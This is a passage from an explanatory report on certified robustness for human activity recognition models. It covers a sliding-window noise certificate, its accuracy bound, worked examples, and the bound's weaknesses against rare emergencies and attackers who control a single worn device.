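A certificate that researchers did test on activity recognition comes from Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*. They used UCI HAR, recorded with phones worn at the waist, and a second dataset of spoken commands. Their system adds random noise to the readings once and runs the model once per window, which makes it much cheaper than MMCert. If a window contains w items and the attacker changes each item by an average distance of ε, the average accuracy over the whole recording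 can fall by at most

w · erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)) ≈ 0.4 · w · ε/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, erf is the Gauss error function, and the approximation holds for small ε. The bound remains valid if the attacker alters the same reading differently in every window that contains it, a freedom that someone attacking a live sensor doesn't have.

Kumar and colleagues report that the certificate gives meaningful guarantees on both tasks, and stronger ones for shorter windows. With two items per window and changes a tenth as large as the noise, the formula limits the fall in accuracy to 8 percentage points. With 500 items, as in the MHealth network if each time step counts as one, the limit is 2,000 points, which guarantees nothing. Adding more noise tightens the bound but makes the activities harder to recognise.

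An average over a long recording is also poorly suited to rare emergencies. A recogniser that labels one window a second produces 86,400 labels a day. A guarantee that accuracy falls by at most one percentage point still allows 864 additional errors a day, and an attacker needs only about ten to hide a one-second fall.

The certificate also limits the total change to the data regardless of which sensor it came from, so the guarantee is no stronger when the attacker can't reach some of the streams. The bound from the work on modality preference accounts for separate streams, but only for perturbations up to a calculated size. When a recogniser combines several worn devices and an attacker fully controls one of them, the simple vote offers the most relevant guarantee, but no one appears to have measured how well it works.
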